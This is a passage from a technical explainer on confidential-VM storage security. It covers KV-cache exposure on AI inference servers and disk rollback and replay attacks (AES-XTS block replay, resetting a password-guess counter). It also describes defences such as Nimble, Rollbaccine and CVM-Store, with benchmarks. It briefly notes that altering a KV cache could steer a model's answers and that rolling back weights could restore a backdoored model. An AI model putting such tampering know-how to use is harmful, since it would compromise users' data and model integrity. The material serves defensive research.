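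AI servers have another kind of temporary data, called the key-value cache or attention state. It holds a language model's intermediate results for each token in a conversation so that the server doesn't have to compute them again. When the GPU's memory fills up, some servers move older parts of this cache to main memory, a local disk or another machine.

In *Extending the Chain of Trust into the KV Cache*, a session at the Boot Security Mastery Conference in September 2026, Arthur Rasmusson of the storage company Lightbits Labs argued that measured boot doesn't cover this data. An attacker who reads the cache may be able to reconstruct parts of the conversation, and one who alters it could steer the model's answers even though the weights and the inference server would still match their hashes.

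Rasmusson proposes attesting the server before it receives any customer's data, encrypting the cache separately for each customer, and checking the integrity of every block. His company sells a product for storing such caches, and the abstract includes no measurements of the overhead. With or without that product, any server that writes its cache to a plain scratch disk gives the host data derived from its customers' prompts. Even if the server encrypts the cache, it needs to keep a current check value for each block in protected memory to prevent the host from substituting an older block.

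## Rollbaccine and CVM-Store: detecting or undoing the replay of old disk contents

Encryption keeps the host from reading a writable disk, but not from returning an older copy of it. This affects the databases, logs and caches in all the systems described so far. AES-XTS, the usual cipher mode, also lets the host choose precisely which old data to return.

### What AES-XTS leaves open

AES-XTS encrypts each sector in separate 16-byte blocks. With cryptsetup's default sector size of 512 bytes, a sector has 32 blocks, and the host can replace any of them without affecting the others.

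The host can garble data without causing an error, and it can also restore a block that it recorded earlier. Suppose one block of a settings file gives a user administrator rights, and the owner later revokes them. The host compares its old copy of the sector with the new one to find the changed block, then restores the old version of that block. The VM decrypts it correctly, so the user is an administrator again, while the sector's other 31 blocks keep their current contents.

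The ciphertext also reveals when data repeats, because the same data in the same sector always gives the same ciphertext. If the VM turns a setting on, off and on again in the same place, the host sees the first ciphertext return. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018) describes this leak and also notes that an observer can locate a change to within one cipher block.

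Finding the right block is easier on a cloud VM than on a private laptop. According to Red Hat's May 2026 threat analysis, Linux disk encryption doesn't randomize where data goes, so a host can start another VM from the same public image and look up where an important file usually lies. The analysis found no good defence in Linux against replay or this kind of observation.

### Why check values do not stop replay

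Brož and colleagues built Linux's support for authenticated disk encryption, in which dm-crypt calculates a keyed check value for each sector and dm-integrity stores it. If the host corrupts a sector or restores just one 16-byte block to its earlier contents, the check fails and the VM gets an error. Some cipher modes also use a new random number for every write, so writing the same data again produces different ciphertext.

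According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page, dm-integrity normally stores its check values between areas of data on the same disk. The host can therefore restore an old sector together with its valid check value. dm-integrity thus raises the smallest unit of replay from 16 bytes to a whole sector, but the host can still choose which sectors to restore.

Brož and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the system for people who get a laptop back after a theft or a border check, and they assumed an attacker with occasional access to the disk. They write that disk encryption alone is not enough against a skilled attacker who controls the whole system, as a confidential VM's host does. They also say that detecting replay requires trusted storage independent of the disk.

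Authenticated encryption also slows writes. To prevent a crash from leaving new data beside an old check value, dm-integrity writes both to a journal before copying them to their final places, which halves write throughput. A faster mode without the journal may miss corruption that happens during a crash. Red Hat notes that cryptsetup still labels authenticated encryption experimental and that distributions don't use it by default.

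### Rollback while the VM runs, and while it is off

An old sector is authentic, because the VM wrote it, but it is not fresh. *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024) describes the usual remedy, a hash tree like dm-verity's whose root changes with every write. The VM keeps the current root in a secure place, and an old sector no longer matches it. Without such a root, the host could replay old blocks that hold ext4 file permissions and give the wrong users access to a file.

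A running VM can keep the root in its encrypted memory, but loses that memory when it restarts. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of rollback attack. In an online attack, the host returns old data while the application is running, and the VM can detect this by comparing each read with hashes in memory. In an offline attack, the host crashes the VM and then restores an older copy of the disk, which the restarted VM can't tell from an ordinary crash.

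Their example is a program that allows ten guesses at a password and keeps the count on disk:

1. The host copies the disk while the count is zero.
2. An attacker makes ten guesses. The program writes the new count to the disk before it answers each one.
3. The host crashes the VM and restores the copy.
4. The VM starts with the right software and the right measurement, receives its disk key and reads a count of zero.
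5. The attacker makes ten more guesses.

An attacker who gets ten guesses per round can guess a four-digit PIN after at most 1,000 restarts. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes the same danger for the messaging service Signal, whose users can back up secrets under a short PIN. Signal limits wrong attempts with a stored counter, which a compromised cloud provider could try to reset.

Rollback protection doesn't prevent the loss of the new count if the program answers before forcing that count to disk. The host could crash the VM in between, which would leave the old count on disk without the host having to restore anything.

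### An older image with a valid hash

Suppose release 1 of a VM image has a flaw in its web server and release 2 fixes it. If the host copies only the old web server's blocks onto release 2's disk, dm-verity rejects them.

The host can instead restore release 1's disk and hash tree together with the kernel command line that contains its root hash. Every block then passes its check. Nothing inside the VM records that release 2 exists, so the VM can't detect the substitution. The attestation report accurately contains release 1's measurement. Angel and colleagues list this case, a confidential VM returned to an operating system with a known vulnerability, among the harms of rollback.

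As with the outdated images in earlier sections, only a verifier or key server that no longer accepts release 1's measurement can reject that release. A transparency log alone isn't enough because it keeps old entries, and clients also need a way to tell which entry is current.

The table compares how the different protections respond when the host restores old data:

| Protection | One 16-byte block | One sector with its check value | The whole disk, while the VM is off |
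|---|---|---|---|
| AES-XTS | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Authenticated encryption with dm-integrity | Rejects it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Hash tree with its root only in the VM's memory | Rejects it | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| dm-verity with a measured root hash | Rejects it | Rejects it | Boots the older release if its command line comes too, but the verifier can refuse it |
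| Writable disk with a trusted record outside the VM | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it, except for changes not yet in the record |

### Why the VM cannot keep the record itself

A small counter that survives restarts and can only go up would be enough to detect replay. The VM would raise it with each new version of the disk, store the number with the data, and refuse a disk whose number was lower than the counter.

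Sommer and colleagues, who built CVM-Store, explain that current confidential VMs have no such counter. Intel SGX offered one, and an SGX program running next to the VM could give the VM access to it. But each update takes 60 to 250 milliseconds, which would limit the VM to recording about 4 to 17 changes per second, and the counter wears out within days. AMD's processors can protect a VM's clock from the host, but the researchers reject this as a substitute because it has its own weaknesses. A VM also can't tell from a clock which version it wrote last.

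A vTPM's counters don't solve the problem either. A stateless vTPM loses them at shutdown, and a host that stores the vTPM's state may be able to restore the old counter along with the old disk.

### Nimble: a ledger in other machines' memory

Nimble keeps the record in a separate service, which maintains ledgers that applications can only append to. Small programs called endorsers hold the end of each ledger in memory protected by SGX or SEV-SNP, and they have no command for returning it to an earlier state.

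An application saves its data in ordinary cloud storage and appends a hash of the data to Nimble's ledger, with a signature covering the hash and its position in the ledger. To read the data back, the application sends Nimble a random number. The endorsers sign this number together with the current end of the ledger, so the host can't reuse an old answer. The application then checks that the data from storage matches the hash in the ledger.

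An application may crash after saving its data but before updating the ledger, so it stores a counter with the data. If this counter is exactly one ahead of the ledger after a restart, the application completes the missing update.

Several endorsers hold the same information, and the application requires signatures from a majority, so the service survives the loss of a few. Angel and colleagues kept the trusted part small enough to prove its core protocol correct with a program verifier. Using Azure's table storage, Nimble handled about 3,000 writes per second. Each write took about 30 milliseconds, and reads took under 3 milliseconds.

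Nimble's main drawback is that developers have to change each application to call it at the right moments. Adapting HDFS, a file system for large data collections, took three person-months.

### Rollbaccine: restoring the disk from another VM

Chu and colleagues designed Rollbaccine to protect applications without changing them. It is a layer in the Linux kernel between the filesystem and the disk, where dm-crypt and dm-verity also sit. It copies every write from the primary, the confidential VM that runs the application, to one or more confidential backup VMs.

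Waiting for a backup after each write would be very slow. But filesystems already mark the writes that must survive a crash, for example when a database commits a transaction. An ordinary disk may lose any other recent write in a power failure, and applications are built to cope with that. Rollbaccine uses these marks as follows:

1. The primary encrypts the block, keeps its hash in memory and gives the write a number.
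2. It writes the block to its own disk and sends a copy to the backup.
3. For an unmarked write, it reports success as soon as its own disk has finished.
4. For a marked write, it waits until the backup confirms that it has received this write and all earlier ones.

In the password example, the program forces each new count to disk, so the backup has the count before the program answers. Reads involve only the primary, which checks each block against the hash in its memory. If a block doesn't match, the primary stops and begins a recovery.

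#### Recovery after a crash or an attack

A restarted VM has lost its hashes, so it can't trust its disk. It gets the hashes from the most up-to-date surviving machine, reads its own disk in full and replaces every block that doesn't match. The application then finds the disk in a state that an ordinary crash could have left. Chu and colleagues call this rollback resistance. Rollback detection, by contrast, prevents the use of old data but may leave the application with no data.

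The host could also fake a crash. The owner would start a replacement while the original kept running, and the host could send some customers to each. Rollbaccine prevents this by giving every restarted machine a new identity and putting it in a new group that excludes the original. CCF, a separate distributed database that also runs in protected environments, records which machines belong to the current group. Rollbaccine needs CCF only for setup and recovery.

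Rollbaccine uses one backup machine by default. If the host shuts down both machines at once, both lose their hashes, and Rollbaccine stops because it can't verify the disk. The host can stop the service this way but can't get Rollbaccine to accept old data. A power failure that took out both machines would also stop the service, so an owner has reason to place them far apart.

#### What the tests measured

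The researchers ran Rollbaccine on SEV-SNP machines in Azure and compared it with an unencrypted local disk that had no backup:

| Workload | Throughput | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database, transaction benchmark | 15% lower | 19% higher |
| HDFS | At most 5% lower | Similar |
| Simulated web server | Similar | Similar |
| Simulated mail server, forcing data to disk every four operations | 71% lower | Up 2.7× |

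The overhead was at most 19% except on the mail workload. Some overheads were low because other bottlenecks limited performance. A single thread limited the HDFS benchmark, and the database transactions often had to wait for one another. When Chu and colleagues tested forced writes on their own, latency rose by as much as 433%, because each forced write waits for a reply from the backup. The round trip to the backup took only 0.3 milliseconds, so a more distant backup would slow these writes further.

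For comparison, Azure's own replicated disk, which many customers already pay for, reduced PostgreSQL's throughput by 35% and doesn't protect against rollback.

With Nimble's batching turned off, Rollbaccine was 208 times faster than Nimble at HDFS operations that write data. Nimble's designers had grouped 100 writes into each ledger update, which is much faster but lets the host undo writes that HDFS has already reported as safe. The two systems were about equally fast for reads.

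The hashes for a 600 GB disk took up 2.4 GB of memory. Moving the lower levels of the hash tree to disk reduced this to 0.15 GB or even 9.6 MB, but added disk reads and writes. After the machine had restarted, recovery took 11 seconds to copy the hashes and about 395 seconds to check the disk.

### CVM-Store: a different structure for each kind of data

Rollbaccine treats every block alike. Sommer and colleagues, whose comparison of dm-verity and LUKS appeared in an earlier section, argue that this wastes effort when an application writes its data only once or only adds to the end. CVM-Store is a program library with three kinds of storage:

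- **Files.** An application writes each file once, and CVM-Store builds a hash tree during the write. The tree never changes afterwards, as on a dm-verity disk. This suits model weights, where a rollback could bring back a version with a known backdoor.
- **Logs.** Each entry contains its own counter value and that of the entry before it, and a keyed check value covers both. If the host removes, swaps or replaces an entry in the middle, the chain no longer fits together. CVM-Store also records the first and last values, so the host can't cut off either end.
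- **Key-value store.** Each stored value has a counter, and a combined hash covers all pairs of keys and counters. The host can't return an old value or quietly delete one.

These structures protect against the replay of individual parts of the data. To prevent the host from restoring the whole disk to an earlier state, CVM-Store uses a counter service outside the VM. CVM-Store groups changes into intervals called epochs. At the end of each epoch, it writes a summary of the current state to disk with a new counter value and sends that value to the service. After a restart, the VM fetches the latest value from the service and rejects a disk with an older one.

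#### What the host can still undo

The host can erase recent work by crashing the VM, and the length of the epoch determines how much. Everything since the last completed epoch may be lost, and CVM-Store will still accept the disk because its counter matches the service's. The loss is at most one epoch in "blocking" mode, which holds back new changes until the previous epoch is complete, but can be two epochs without blocking. Any older state fails the counter comparison.

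Losing a quarter of a second of work hardly matters for a training run that saves its progress periodically, but it matters for the password counter, because an attacker could make several guesses within one epoch and have the host crash the VM before the epoch ends. The counter program should therefore complete an epoch before it answers each guess, which CVM-Store allows. Every restart also requires a new attestation before the VM receives its disk key, so the owner has a chance to notice a long series of restarts.

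#### Speed with and without the counter

With objects of 64 MB or more, CVM-Store on one processor core wrote at up to 6.6 GiB per second, within about 1% of the drive's raw speed, and read at up to 13.3 GiB per second, within 1 to 19% of the raw speed. It bypasses the kernel's disk driver and encrypts one piece of data while the drive transfers another. Without this overlap, a test run took 70 to 76% longer.

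In those measurements, CVM-Store updated its counter only at shutdown. A separate test used blocking mode with epochs of 1 to 281 milliseconds and a simulated 5-millisecond round trip to the counter service. Files and logs took about 8% longer with the shortest epoch and about 2.5% longer with the longest. The key-value store took 1 to 3% longer. A slower counter service would increase these slowdowns, and Sommer and colleagues report that existing services take 1 to 76 milliseconds per update.

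CVM-Store saved the state of a language model in training at about 6.5 GB per second, compared with 5.6 GB per second for Rollbaccine. The in-memory database Redis ran about twice as fast on CVM-Store as on Rollbaccine when it had to secure every operation. CVM-Store performs poorly with small files, reaching only 29% of the speed of an unprotected ext4 disk on a mail workload.

Applications have to use CVM-Store's functions instead of ordinary file operations, and they can't change part of an existing file. PostgreSQL updates its files in place, so it would need substantial rewriting for CVM-Store, but it could run on Rollbaccine unchanged.

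### What each system trusts outside the VM

All three systems assume that the processor's isolation works, and all three need something outside the VM to remember the latest state:

| | Nimble | Rollbaccine | CVM-Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the latest state | Endorsers' protected memory | Hashes in the memory of the primary and backups | External counter service |
| Other trusted parties | None for the ledger beyond the endorsers' code | CCF, and whoever gives restarted machines new identities | The party that checks the VM and sends its keys |
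| Changes to the application | Calls to the ledger | None | Use of CVM-Store's library |
| After a rollback | Application detects it | VM repairs its disk from a surviving machine | VM refuses the old disk |

The counter service in CVM-Store needs the most scrutiny, because CVM-Store assumes that the service is trustworthy and leaves the choice of service to the user. A host that ran an unprotected counter could set it back together with the disk. Nimble and Rollbaccine can run on the untrusted provider's machines because attestation identifies the code that holds the record, although the provider can still switch those machines off.

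Owners sometimes want to return to an older state, for example after a faulty update or a corrupted database. CVM-Store permits this if the trusted party supplies the older copy's counter value. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, object that earlier defences treat every rollback as an attack, and present REBOUND, which allows authorized rollbacks. REBOUND checks each version change to programs, configuration or data against a policy and records it in a log that reveals tampering. Anyone who can authorize a rollback can also bring back a vulnerable version, but auditors can see the rollback in the log.
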